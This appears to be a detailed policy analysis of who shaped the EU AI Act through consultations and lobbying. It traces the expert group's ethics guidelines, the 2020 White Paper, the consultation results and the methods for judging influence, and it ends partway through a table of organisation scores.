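# Who shaped the EU AI Act through public consultation, and how much it mattered

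## How the AI Act was made and where outsiders could speak

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of national ministers, adopted it in the spring of 2024 and amended it in the summer of 2026. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) described it as the most far-reaching international attempt to regulate AI. It covers every sector except the military.

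Companies, trade associations, campaign groups, trade unions, academics and private citizens all tried to shape the text. Some replied to the Commission's open calls for comment, some lobbied through meetings, private papers, open letters and campaigns, and many did both. Parts of the finished law closely match what one or other of these groups requested. It is much harder to tell whether the requests caused the match, and the answer depends partly on when outsiders could speak and to whom.

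### What the Act regulates

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels by the harm they can do, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

The Act bans practices in its highest risk category. The 2024 text listed eight: harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character), predicting that a particular person will commit a crime, scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, sorting people by biometric data to infer protected characteristics, and real-time remote biometric identification by the police in public places. Some of these bans have exceptions. The 2026 amendment added a ninth, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

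Companies may sell and use high-risk systems only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A system can count as high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as the AI in a surgical robot, or because it serves a purpose listed in an annex to the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Before the system goes on sale, its provider (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. For most high-risk systems, the provider may do this itself.

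Below that are systems with transparency duties only. A chatbot, for example, has to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems are free of new obligations. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wrote in his slides *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness* that most AI falls into this last group. He estimated that under 1% of AI systems are banned and between 5% and 15% are high-risk, but complained that the boundaries of both groups are blurry.

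The Act covers general-purpose AI in a separate chapter, because a model that can do many tasks has no single purpose by which to judge its risk. Providers of such models must give documentation to the companies that build on them, unless the model is free and open source and is not among the most capable. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", have extra duties such as testing, even if the model is open source. Zenner illustrates how these rules apply with an example in which OpenAI supplies a model and the software company SAP builds a recruitment tool on it, which makes SAP the provider of a high-risk system. The city hall of Hamburg uses the tool to hire staff, which makes it a "deployer" with its own duties. The job applicant has a right to complain and to receive an explanation.

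The Act takes effect in stages. The original bans have applied since February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the 2024 text, the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. The amendment in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

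### From the White Paper to the Official Journal

Like most EU laws, the AI Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission drafts a law, Parliament and the Council each decide what changes they want, and the two then have to agree on an identical text. The EU institutions gave outsiders a formal, open way to comment while the Commission was preparing the draft and for a few months after its publication, but not again until the Act had become law.

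Public preparation of the AI Act began on 19 February 2020, when the Commission published its White Paper, a policy paper with options for regulating AI, and opened a consultation on it. Anyone could fill in the online questionnaire or send a position paper, a free-form statement of what they wanted. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) page records that the questions covered support for AI in the economy, options for a regulatory framework, and safety and liability. That summer the Commission also invited comments on its "inception impact assessment", a short early paper that sketches the problem and possible remedies. Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020) reported that the assessment set out four options, from no change to binding criteria for all AI applications.

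Commission officials then drafted the law and a full impact assessment, which compares the costs and benefits of each option. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal body that checks the quality of such assessments, received a revised version on 23 February 2021. It let the department go ahead, provided that the department took the board's recommendations into account before consulting other departments. The public had no open way to comment at this stage. Companies and campaign groups could still ask for meetings with officials, and lobbyists with good contacts had an advantage in knowing what to ask about. The commissioners adopted the draft on 21 April 2021.

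Five days later the Commission opened a feedback round on the published draft. It first set 28 June as the closing date, but the round ran until 6 August and drew 304 replies, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra, a site for legal publications. Unlike the people who had answered the questionnaire a year earlier, respondents in 2021 could react to actual articles, which makes their requests easier to compare with the final wording. But the Commission had already settled its text, and the replies went to Parliament and Council as material for their debates.

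| Open call | Subject | Dates | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Paper consultation | Options for regulating and supporting AI | 19 February to 14 June 2020 | 1,215 |
| Comments on the early impact assessment | Four possible approaches to a law | 23 July to 10 September 2020 | More than 130 |
| Feedback round | The published draft law | 26 April to 6 August 2021 | 304 |

The number of replies is a poor guide to their weight, because a citizen who ticked a few boxes counts the same as an association that attached a long paper on behalf of thousands of firms.

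The Council's work was the hardest for outsiders to follow. Officials from the 27 governments met in its Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, and their papers were marked LIMITE, which restricts them to a fixed circle of recipients. One such paper, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), is a table of comments on the draft from 17 member states. It is dated 18 November 2021, and the Council made only part of it public, on 25 January 2022. Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic, which chaired the Council in turn for six months each, circulated compromise texts, which are revised drafts meant to help the member states agree. Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December 2022.

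Anyone who wanted to affect that position had to go through a government. Some governments made this easy, as the Government of Ireland did with its public *Call for views in response to the European Commission proposal*. In Germany, the parliament's digital affairs committee invited experts to a hearing on 26 September 2022, and Catelijne Muller (2022), of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, prepared written answers to its 18 questions. It is difficult to tell from outside how often national channels like these changed a government's position in Brussels, because those positions were mostly confidential.

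Parliament worked more in the open. The committees for the internal market and for civil liberties led the work, and five others contributed. The lead committees' rapporteurs, the members who steer a text through Parliament, were Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. Their draft report was public, so outsiders could read what they wanted to change. Parliament had no questionnaire, and people who wanted a change wrote to the members or met them. *AI Act and Open Source*, a timeline that the digital policy think tank Open Future kept throughout the process, includes a letter to the rapporteurs about the treatment of open-source AI from Open Future, Creative Commons, Wikimedia, GitHub, Hugging Face and others. The letter was public, but it was still lobbying in the sense used above. The committees' report contained 771 amendments, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023.

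The two positions then went into trilogue, where negotiators for Parliament and Council meet behind closed doors, with the Commission taking part, and trade changes until they have a common text. EU law-makers settle most contested legislation this way. Outsiders cannot attend, and no official consultation asks for their views. There is also no full public record of who proposed what, which makes it hard to trace a sentence in the Act back to its origin. Open Future's timeline had to rely on the press for this stage. Its account of the meetings of 2 and 3 October 2023 comes from a newsletter quoting the news service Contexte, and its account of the last round comes from a compromise document that the news site Euractiv had seen. Lobbying continued throughout, and the lobbyists were often working from the same leaks. The negotiators reached agreement on 9 December 2023.

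The final votes were yes-or-no decisions on the agreed text, so outsiders could no longer get its wording changed. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May. The presidents of the two institutions signed the Act on 13 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal, where EU laws are published, on 12 July. The 2026 amendment went through the same final steps. Parliament voted on it in June, the Council gave final approval at the end of that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported, and it was signed on 8 July.

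Almost three years passed between the end of the last open call for feedback and the Council's final vote. Lawmakers wrote the entire chapter on general-purpose models during that time. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than a year after the call had closed.

### Agreement is not yet influence

Replies to an open call are good evidence of what people wanted, or at least of what they were willing to say they wanted. Tallberg and colleagues used 505 submissions from the 2020 consultation to map the preferences of businesses and other groups. Showing that a submission had an effect takes more evidence. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, the political scientist Andreas Dür (2008) adopted a definition of influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and the outcome.

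Dür gave several reasons why this relation is hard to see. Groups work through many channels at once, and some of these require no visible act. A government may treat an industry leniently simply because it fears losing investment. Groups also oppose each other, so one that seems to have gained nothing may have prevented something worse. Influence can also happen early. If a trade association has already shaped the Commission's draft, it can stay quiet during the parliamentary stage, and a researcher who looks only at that stage will conclude that it had no power.

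The usual shortcut for measuring influence is preference attainment, the degree to which an outcome matches what an actor asked for. It can capture secret lobbying, because any influence that worked should be visible in the outcome, and researchers can apply it to hundreds of requests. But it also counts matches that would have happened anyway, so Dür judged that it tends to overestimate influence. The main alternative, process-tracing, follows events from request to decision. It tends to underestimate influence, because influence that left no documents looks the same as no influence. Many documents will be missing for the AI Act, because its decisive bargaining took place in a closed working party and a closed trilogue. Dür recommended combining the two methods.

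Even matching submissions to the final text is not simple. In an invented example, a patients' association writes in the 2021 feedback round that makers of hospital triage software, which ranks patients by urgency, should publish eight error figures, including the error rate for patients over 75. A manufacturers' association replies that three are enough. Existing law requires none, and the final text requires five, including the one for patients over 75.

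The law set the number at five, closer to the three the manufacturers wanted than to the patients' eight, so by distance alone the manufacturers did better. But without a new law the number would have stayed at zero. Compared with that, the law came five steps closer to what the patients wanted and only one step closer to what the manufacturers wanted. Researchers call the zero in this example the reversion point, and *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success differ depending on whether they take it into account.

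Three tests help to decide whether a match like this one deserves to count as likely influence.

To pass the timing test, a request must come before the change. Suppose the over-75 figure first appears in Parliament's text of June 2023. The patients' paper dates from July 2021, so its request would pass. The test is easy to apply and rules out a surprising number of requests, because groups often praise or repeat wording that is already in a draft.

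The request has to be specific enough to recognise in the text, such as one asking for error rates for patients over 75. A call for more transparency would match almost any law about AI, and hundreds of respondents will have made it.

A rival cause is anyone or anything else that could have produced the same wording, such as another group, a government, an older law, an international guideline or a scandal in the news. For example, a health ministry might have put the same age limit into its comments in the Council, with both the ministry and the patients copying it from a medical guideline. The patients' request would still match the final text perfectly and would still have come first, but the guideline would explain the wording just as well. If an explanatory note by the rapporteur cited the patients' paper, their influence would again be the more likely explanation.

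Passing all three tests suggests that a request had influence but doesn't prove it. A request that fails the test for rival causes may still have mattered, perhaps by giving a minister who already held the view something to cite. A big lobbying effort is no substitute for the tests, because such efforts don't always succeed. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied the positions of more than a thousand non-state actors on EU legislation and found that business was less successful overall than citizen groups. Business could protect its interests when few groups were in conflict over an issue or when Parliament had a restricted role.

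## The expert group and the White Paper, 2018 to early 2020

Applying the timing test to the 2020 consultation requires knowing what the Commission had already settled when it asked the public. For instance, a respondent who called for human oversight of AI in May 2020 was repeating a position the Commission had endorsed in April 2019. Much of what the Commission had settled came from a group of outside experts who started work in June 2018.

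### The expert group

The European Commission asked the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence for voluntary ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and for recommendations on policy and investment for the EU institutions and the member states. In its call for members, the Commission stated that neither document would bind it to any follow-up. It planned for up to 30 members but appointed 52. It received about 500 applications, according to AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that monitors automated decision-making and held one of the seats.

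Some members left and the Commission replaced them from a reserve list. The final group had 50 members: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, 6 from civil society and 4 from public bodies. Breton (2022), then the commissioner for the internal market, gave these figures in answer to a parliamentary question. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 people from companies among the original 52 members, or 26, half the group, when they included trade associations. They also counted four specialists in ethics and ten consumer and civil rights organisations. On either count, industry was the largest bloc but fell just short of a majority.

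Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that industry dominated it. In her view, the software company SAP had three voices: its own AI expert, the trade association DigitalEurope, and the group's chairman, who was on SAP's supervisory board. The lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory later made the same complaint in *The lobbying ghost in the machine*. Breton answered that the group's work covered far more than ethics, and that the Commission needed companies of different sizes and sectors.

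Smuha (2019), who had coordinated the group for the Commission, gave a different defence in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group's rules required consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed, so no constituency could impose its views on the others. Any member could also write a dissenting opinion, and none did. But consensus makes it easier for a bloc to keep text out, which is what the critics said industry had done.

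### The dispute over red lines

The group published draft guidelines on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. It wrote that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines centre on seven requirements, which the European Commission endorsed the same day and summarises on its page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). People should be able to oversee AI systems, which should be safe and technically robust. Those who build and use the systems should protect privacy, handle data properly, be open about how the systems work, and avoid unfair bias. AI should also benefit society and the environment, and someone should be accountable for its results, with audits and redress.

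Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who represented the European University Association in the group, was unhappy about what the guidelines lacked. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, had been assigned to define "red lines", or what nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. He said industry members then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, as the member who made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

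Other documents confirm the deletion, though not who was behind it. The law firm Freshfields' note *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* records that an earlier, leaked draft had a section of "Red Lines" listing uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's published *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the section had become "critical concerns", with a note that the members could not agree how far, if at all, the listed uses raised concerns. The red lines therefore disappeared before the public could comment on them. In *AI at the service of society*, Metzinger (2019) told an audience at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019 that no non-negotiable red lines were left. The claim that industry caused this is plausible, since the two members who made it were present and the person they blamed did not deny it,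 but it rests only on their account, and they had lost the argument.

Companies do not seem to have caused every deletion. The December draft also had a passage on "longer-term concerns", which covered artificial consciousness, machines that act on their own moral judgments, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The group called such scenarios improbable but potentially very harmful. Klöver and Fanta reported that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed, and only a footnote survived. According to Smuha, members argued about the subject until the last hour of their last meeting and often did not divide by stakeholder group. Safety-focused groups later raised these long-term concerns in debates over the Act.

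In a newspaper article, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* reproduces in part, Metzinger called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best text on the subject in the world. By "ethics washing" he meant that companies keep an ethical debate going to delay or prevent laws. Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger with passages that were left out of the final version, agreed with him in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

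Smuha replied that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, so anyone who disliked this should complain to the Commission. The group had stated in the text that the guidelines were no substitute for regulation, and the EU had never announced a pause in making new laws. She did not discuss the red lines by name, but she quoted a passage under which an AI system should not go ahead in a given form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The passage sets a limit but names no uses, so a company applying the guidelines decides for itself when the limit has been reached.

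### From voluntary guidelines to a promised law

Smuha also pointed to the group's second document, and here the record supports her. On 26 June 2019 the group published its policy and investment recommendations, for which Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl had shared drafting responsibility. Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* reported that the document called for 33 actions. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quoted the group's warning to governments that pervasive AI surveillance would be "extremely dangerous" if they took it to extremes. According to Smuha's summary, the group's two main requests on regulation were that the EU explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" and consider compulsory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The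 subjects that had lost their status as red lines had therefore returned within three months as candidates for legislation.

In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations of the EU High-Level Expert Group*, Veale (2020) found the recommendations deficient in framing, representation and expertise, and thought they neglected power and infrastructure in the digital economy.

That same summer Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office. The Commission was therefore politically committed to legislating more than six months before it asked the public whether new rules were necessary. Within the 100 days it published the White Paper instead of a legislative proposal.

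### The leaked draft

In January 2020 Reuters and other outlets obtained an 18-page draft of the White Paper that proposed a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places, which the final version left out. According to the passages in Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*, the ban would have applied to public authorities and private companies for perhaps three to five years, while officials worked out how to assess the technology and manage its risks. TechSpot's *The European Union considering temporary facial recognition ban* quotes another sentence from the draft, which allowed exceptions for research and for "security purposes". Much police use might have continued if lawmakers had defined the security exception broadly.

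When the final text appeared without the ban, the law firm Mayer Brown (2020) noted that various stakeholders had voiced concerns about it straight after the leak. Their objections may have led the Commission to drop the ban, but the leaked draft had already expressed doubts about it. *European Union Contemplates Banning Facial Recognition For Three To Five Years* (Samsel, 2020) reported that the draft called the ban a "far-reaching measure" that might hold back the technology. The ban was also only one of five options, and the draft favoured a combination of three others, according to Techdirt's *Leaked Document Suggests Possible Facial Recognition Ban In Europe*. The objectors may have hastened the end of a proposal that the Commission was unlikely to adopt anyway.

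### What the White Paper proposed

The White Paper of 19 February 2020 was based on a distinction between high-risk applications of AI and all others. The European Commission proposed that an application should normally count as high-risk only if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the particular use was also risky. Software that schedules hospital appointments would meet only the first condition, because a fault in it would not normally do serious harm. The new law would list all the high-risk sectors.

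The Commission named some uses that would be high-risk in every sector: recruitment and other uses affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance. Without this exception, the rules would probably not have covered a supermarket chain that sorted job applications with AI, since retail was unlikely to be listed as a high-risk sector.

High-risk applications would have to meet requirements under six headings:

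- **Training data** broad enough to cover dangerous situations, and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination.
- **Records** of the data and of how the developers built and tested the system, so that inspectors could trace a bad decision back.
- **Information** for those who use the system about its purpose, limits and expected accuracy. People should also know when they are dealing with a machine.
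- **Robustness and accuracy**, including resistance to attacks.
- **Human oversight**, which could mean that a person approves each decision before it takes effect, reviews it afterwards, or can press a stop button, as in a driverless car.
- **Specific requirements for remote biometric identification.**

The Commission wrote very little under the last heading, remote biometric identification. It noted that existing data protection law allowed this only where it was justified, proportionate and subject to safeguards, and announced a "broad European debate" on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify it in public places. On this point, the Commission was asking the public a question it had not answered itself.

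The Commission also wanted high-risk applications to pass a conformity assessment before they went on sale. This could include testing, inspection or certification, and checks of the algorithms and training data. Systems that kept learning after release might need repeated assessments. Outside bodies appointed by the member states could carry out the assessments, and the Commission argued that their independence would increase trust. Developers of other applications could choose to use a quality label, and its requirements would then bind them. The rules would cover every company offering AI in the EU, wherever it was based. People who commented on the draft guidelines in early 2019 had made a similar point when they objected that "made in Europe" was too narrow an aim. But the EU's data protection law already applied to companies based elsewhere, so the Commission could have proposed this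 without them.

The Commission did not propose banning any application outright. It mentioned a scheme from Germany's Data Ethics Commission with five levels, from no regulation to a complete ban, but did not adopt a similar one.

Two months later Metzinger and a fellow member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, criticised the White Paper in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They thought the prior assessment was its strongest proposal. They objected mainly to the sector list, arguing that applications move between sectors and that anything not classed as high-risk could enter the market unchecked. They also complained that the Commission had written the paper without direct input from the group, mostly ignored its detailed proposals, and left its members to read about the result in the press.

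### How much of the guidelines survived

The European Commission, by contrast, lists the White Paper among the initiatives that drew on the group's work. Both accounts can be true if officials used the published guidelines without consulting the people who wrote them. Comparing the guidelines with the White Paper and the 2024 Act shows how much carried over.

| Expert group's guidelines, April 2019 | White Paper, February 2020 | AI Act, 2024: requirements for high-risk systems |
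|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | Human oversight (Article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and accuracy | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15); risk management (Article 9) |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data | Data and data governance (Article 10) |
| Transparency | Information; records | Information for deployers (Article 13); automatic logs (Article 12) |
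| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Training data that represent different groups | Checks of the data for bias (Article 10) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No requirement | No requirement; voluntary codes only (Article 95) |
| Accountability | Records | Technical documentation (Article 11); automatic logs (Article 12) |
| No separate requirement | Specific requirements for remote biometric identification | Two people must confirm a match, with some exceptions (Article 14) |

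Six of the seven requirements have a counterpart in both later texts, although often a narrower one. Fairness, for example, became largely a matter of data quality. The Commission left the seventh, societal and environmental well-being, out of its binding requirements, even though it wrote at length about climate policy elsewhere in the White Paper. Risk management has only a faint precedent in the White Paper, which says under robustness that developers should consider risks in advance.

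There is also direct evidence that the group influenced this part of the Act. The Commission wrote in the White Paper that it had drawn up its list of proposed requirements "taking into account" the group's guidelines. More than 350 organisations had tested the group's checklist for applying those guidelines, and the Commission reported learning from this trial that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. All three then appeared among its proposed requirements.

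The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was another possible source besides the expert group. It adopted similar principles in May 2019. Several experts sat on both bodies, and the Commission also took part in the OECD's work.

A 2020 submission that asked for good training data, record-keeping or human oversight therefore cannot be credited with the articles on those subjects, though it could still have affected their details. Respondents had more room to influence the sector list, the choice between outside assessors and self-assessment, the voluntary label, and whether the law should ban anything.

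## What 1,215 respondents told the Commission in 2020

The questionnaire that accompanied the White Paper covered all four of these points, but it offered a ban as an answer only for remote biometric identification. Respondents mostly ticked boxes, though they could add comments of up to 500 characters and upload a position paper. The European Commission's final report, *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (November 2020), gives the fullest account of the answers. It followed a short summary in July.

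### Who answered

The Commission received 1,215 replies through the online questionnaire, 84% of them from the EU, and slightly more than 400 position papers. AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), an electronics industry association's notice about the July summary, gives a total of "over 1250", which includes position papers submitted without a questionnaire. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the draft law also uses the higher number. The small difference suggests that only a few dozen of the position papers came in separately. Tallberg and colleagues, who worked from the published replies, started with 1,216 and did not explain the extra one.

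The study covers only organisations. It excludes 460 replies that did not identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU, leaving 505 organisations. Of these, 201 were companies or business associations, 109 were NGOs or consumer groups, and 85 were academic or research institutions. The other 110 included trade unions and public authorities. Only 52 of the 201 business respondents worked in technology. The rest included consultancies, manufacturers and retailers, so the figures for business respondents do not represent AI developers specifically.

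The respondents were a self-selected group of people and organisations that had heard of the consultation and had the interest and time to fill in a long form on a Commission website before it closed. A company could respond both directly and through its trade association.

Researchers disagree about how badly this skews EU consultations. Some of the earlier studies that Tallberg and colleagues reviewed found that the Commission had limited the imbalance, while others found too much business participation, especially on technical subjects that the public ignores. AI was a technical subject in 2020, which should have made the bias worse, but it was also in the news, which should have made it milder. Tallberg and colleagues saw no serious imbalance by type of organisation or by country, except for a large number of groups based in Belgium, where many lobby groups keep an office near the EU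 institutions. They also noted that nobody can measure the bias, because nobody knows the full population of organisations with a stake in AI. The percentages describe the respondents and are a poor guide to what Europeans in general thought.

### Support for a new law

The Commission asked whether existing EU law could deal with concerns about AI. Of those who answered, 42% saw a need for new legislation, 33% thought current legislation might have some gaps, and 3% considered it fully sufficient. Another 18% ticked "other" and 4% had no opinion. The groups differed widely on this and several other questions. In the table, SMEs are small and medium-sized companies, and a dash marks a figure missing from the text of the Commission's report.

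| Position | All | Citizens | Business | Large companies | SMEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation is needed | 42% | 56% | 19% | 11% | 41% |
| New duties should apply only to high-risk uses | 43% | 39% | 55% | 63% | 53% |
| Never allow biometric identification in public places | 28% | 55% | 4% | – | – |
| Amend the Product Liability Directive for AI | 61% | – | 38% | 32% | 62% |

SMEs wanted a new law almost as often as respondents overall, and nearly four times as often as large companies. The business total of 19% is much closer to the large companies' figure, so quoting it alone hides the SMEs' view. SMEs and large companies split in the same way over the Product Liability Directive, the EU law that makes producers pay for damage caused by defective products. The Commission did not explain either gap. It planned to handle liability in a separate initiative, so the answers about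 the directive have little bearing on the AI Act.

The answers on legislation are somewhat ambiguous because the options overlapped. A person can believe both that current law has gaps and that a new law should fill them. *Supplemental Feedback to the European Commission on its White Paper* (2020), from SHERPA, an EU-funded research project on the ethics of AI, includes a completed form with both views in the box for "other". *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from AmCham EU, a lobby group for American companies, uses the same box to argue that existing law would often be enough. The 18% who ticked "other" therefore include both supporters and sceptics of a new law, and the 42% figure for a new law may understate how many respondents would have accepted one.

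### Who supported the definition of high risk

Respondents were more divided on which systems a law should cover. While 43% agreed that new compulsory duties should apply only to high-risk applications, 31% disagreed and about a fifth chose "other". Some of the opposition was to having only two risk levels, high and low, which academics and civil society groups often called too crude. That objection is compatible with wanting a law that grades systems by risk.

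The Commission then asked whether respondents agreed with the White Paper's way of identifying high-risk applications, which combined sector and use. It reported that 59% of the answers were in favour. But the Commission's percentages generally leave out people who skipped the question, and only 449 of the 1,215 participants answered this one. That means about 265 people, or 22% of all participants, said they agreed.

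The Commission took the low number of answers to mean that many people had no clear opinion. The completed forms that some organisations published suggest another cause, which is that the form may have shown the question only to respondents who agreed to limit duties to high-risk uses. The question appears in the form from AmCham EU, which supported the division into two levels. It is missing from the forms of four respondents that had not simply agreed to the limit: SHERPA, the Open Society European Policy Institute (Valenti and Beltrà, 2020, *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*), the digital security association Eurosmart (2020, *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*), and ACT (2020), a trade association for app developers.

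The online form therefore seems to have shown the question only to people who had just answered "yes" to the limit. The numbers are consistent with this. If all 449 had answered "yes", and "yes" made up 42.5% of the answers to the previous question, then about 1,056 people, or 87% of participants, answered that previous question.

If this is right, the 59% measures support among people who had already accepted the Commission's basic scheme, and about four in ten of them did not endorse its definition. Most of those who rejected the scheme would probably have rejected the definition too, but the Commission did not ask them. The 22% also does not show that the other 78% were opposed.

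Missing answers matter much less on most questions. Between 433 and 451 of the 505 organisations in the Tallberg study gave a rating on each question about concerns and requirements.

### Facial recognition, outside checks and the label

The Commission offered six answers on biometric identification in public places. Of those who answered, about 28% wanted it never to be allowed, 29% wanted no use until the EU had a specific guideline or law, 20% wanted further requirements or conditions, and 6% thought existing rules were enough. Therefore 57% opposed using the technology under the rules of the time, though about half of them might have been satisfied with a guideline, which need not be binding.

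Support for a ban was highest among citizens, at 55%, and only 5% had no opinion. It was 29% among civil society organisations, 15% among academics, and 4% among both public authorities and business. Most public authorities, 58%, wanted specific EU rules first. Business was the most permissive group, with 30% willing to allow the technology in certain cases and 13% wanting no further rules. Another 30% of business respondents had no opinion.

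The overall figure of 28% depends heavily on how many citizens took part. Citizens must have made up about a third of those who answered, given how few of the other respondents wanted a ban. If the five groups had counted equally, support for a ban would have been 21%.

On enforcement, the main dispute was whether companies should check their own high-risk systems or have an outside body do it. External assessment got 28% and self-assessment 21%, while 3% wanted only inspections after a system was on sale. The most popular answer, at 62%, was a combination of checks before sale and enforcement afterwards. The shares total more than 100% because respondents could tick more than one box, as Valenti and Beltrà did.

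The seven-point lead for external assessment means little, because at least half of the respondents ticked neither of the two boxes. Support for the combination is also hard to interpret, because that option doesn't specify who does the checking before sale. AmCham EU favoured a combination in which companies assess themselves first, while Valenti and Beltrà ticked the combination but insisted that providers should never assess themselves. Industry's written comments generally favoured self-assessment, while civil society groups wanted independent bodies involved. In their position papers, some academics supported independent testing centres and others feared that tests before sale would become a barrier to digital trade.

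In the tick-box answers, half of the respondents thought a voluntary label for systems that are not high-risk would be useful and 34% did not, but the Commission found the written comments rather negative. Some commenters distrusted self-regulation, others worried about the cost, and others expected the label to favour big firms that could afford it. People with an objection have more reason to write a comment, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

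### How the questions shaped the answers

The Commission listed six concerns about AI, such as threats to safety and discriminatory outcomes, and asked respondents to rate the importance of each from 1 to 5. Wahl (2020), in *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper*, wrote that 90% of participants feared AI would violate fundamental rights. But respondents rated only how important the concern was, so a company that takes the issue seriously and considers its own products harmless could have given it a 5.

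Industry respondents complained that the form had no matching question about benefits. ACT told the Commission that the question was "framed negatively", and the French aerospace company Thales also thought the consultation focused too much on concerns. Critics of AI had the opposite complaint about the first part of the form, which asked people to rate ways of promoting the technology. Valenti and Beltrà replied that promoting AI should not be a goal in itself.

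Respondents could also rate everything highly. Nobody had to say which requirements they would give up if the law could include only three, or how much cost they would accept. Between 83% and 91% considered each of the six proposed requirements important or very important. Five of these matched headings in the White Paper, from training data to human oversight. The sixth, "clear liability and safety rules", replaced the White Paper's specific requirements for biometric identification. Groups also tended to rate highly whatever would help them. Partnerships with the private sector, for instance, were important to 96% of business respondents, compared with 72% of all respondents.

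The form started from the White Paper's approach. The Commission asked whether duties should apply only to high-risk uses and whether other systems should have a label. It did not ask how the law should define AI, what to do about systems with no single purpose, or which uses to ban apart from biometric identification. Respondents who wanted to raise these subjects had to use a comment box or a position paper.

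According to the European Commission, civil society groups used their papers to ask for bans on biometric identification and on systems that profile, score or manipulate people. They also repeatedly proposed a compulsory human rights impact assessment for all AI and a public register of automated decision-making systems. Some wanted more levels of risk, as in the German scheme that the White Paper mentioned but did not adopt. In their papers, businesses broadly accepted mandatory requirements for high-risk systems but found the definition of high risk unclear and worried about paperwork. Some business respondents thought the definition of AI was too broad, while some civil society groups thought it too narrow. The Commission mostly summarised the papers with words such as "some" and "a large majority" and gave few counts, so it is hard to tell how common each request was.

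### Scores for 505 organisations

Tallberg and colleagues used the tick-box answers to compare types of organisation more systematically. They gave each organisation two scores from 1 to 5. The first, concern about AI, averages its ratings for the six concerns. The second, which they called regulatory stringency, averages its ratings for the six requirements. An organisation that rated four requirements at 5 and two at 4 would score 4.67 for stringency.

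They expected companies to put innovation ahead of protection more often than other organisations, because companies depend on profit. They tested this with linear regression, which here estimates the average score for each type of organisation and its uncertainty. They allowed for the possibility that organisations from the same country might answer alike. Some organisations skipped questions, so the estimates use answers from 411 organisations for concern and 427 for stringency.

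| Type of organisation | Number in the sample | Concern about AI | Regulatory stringency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

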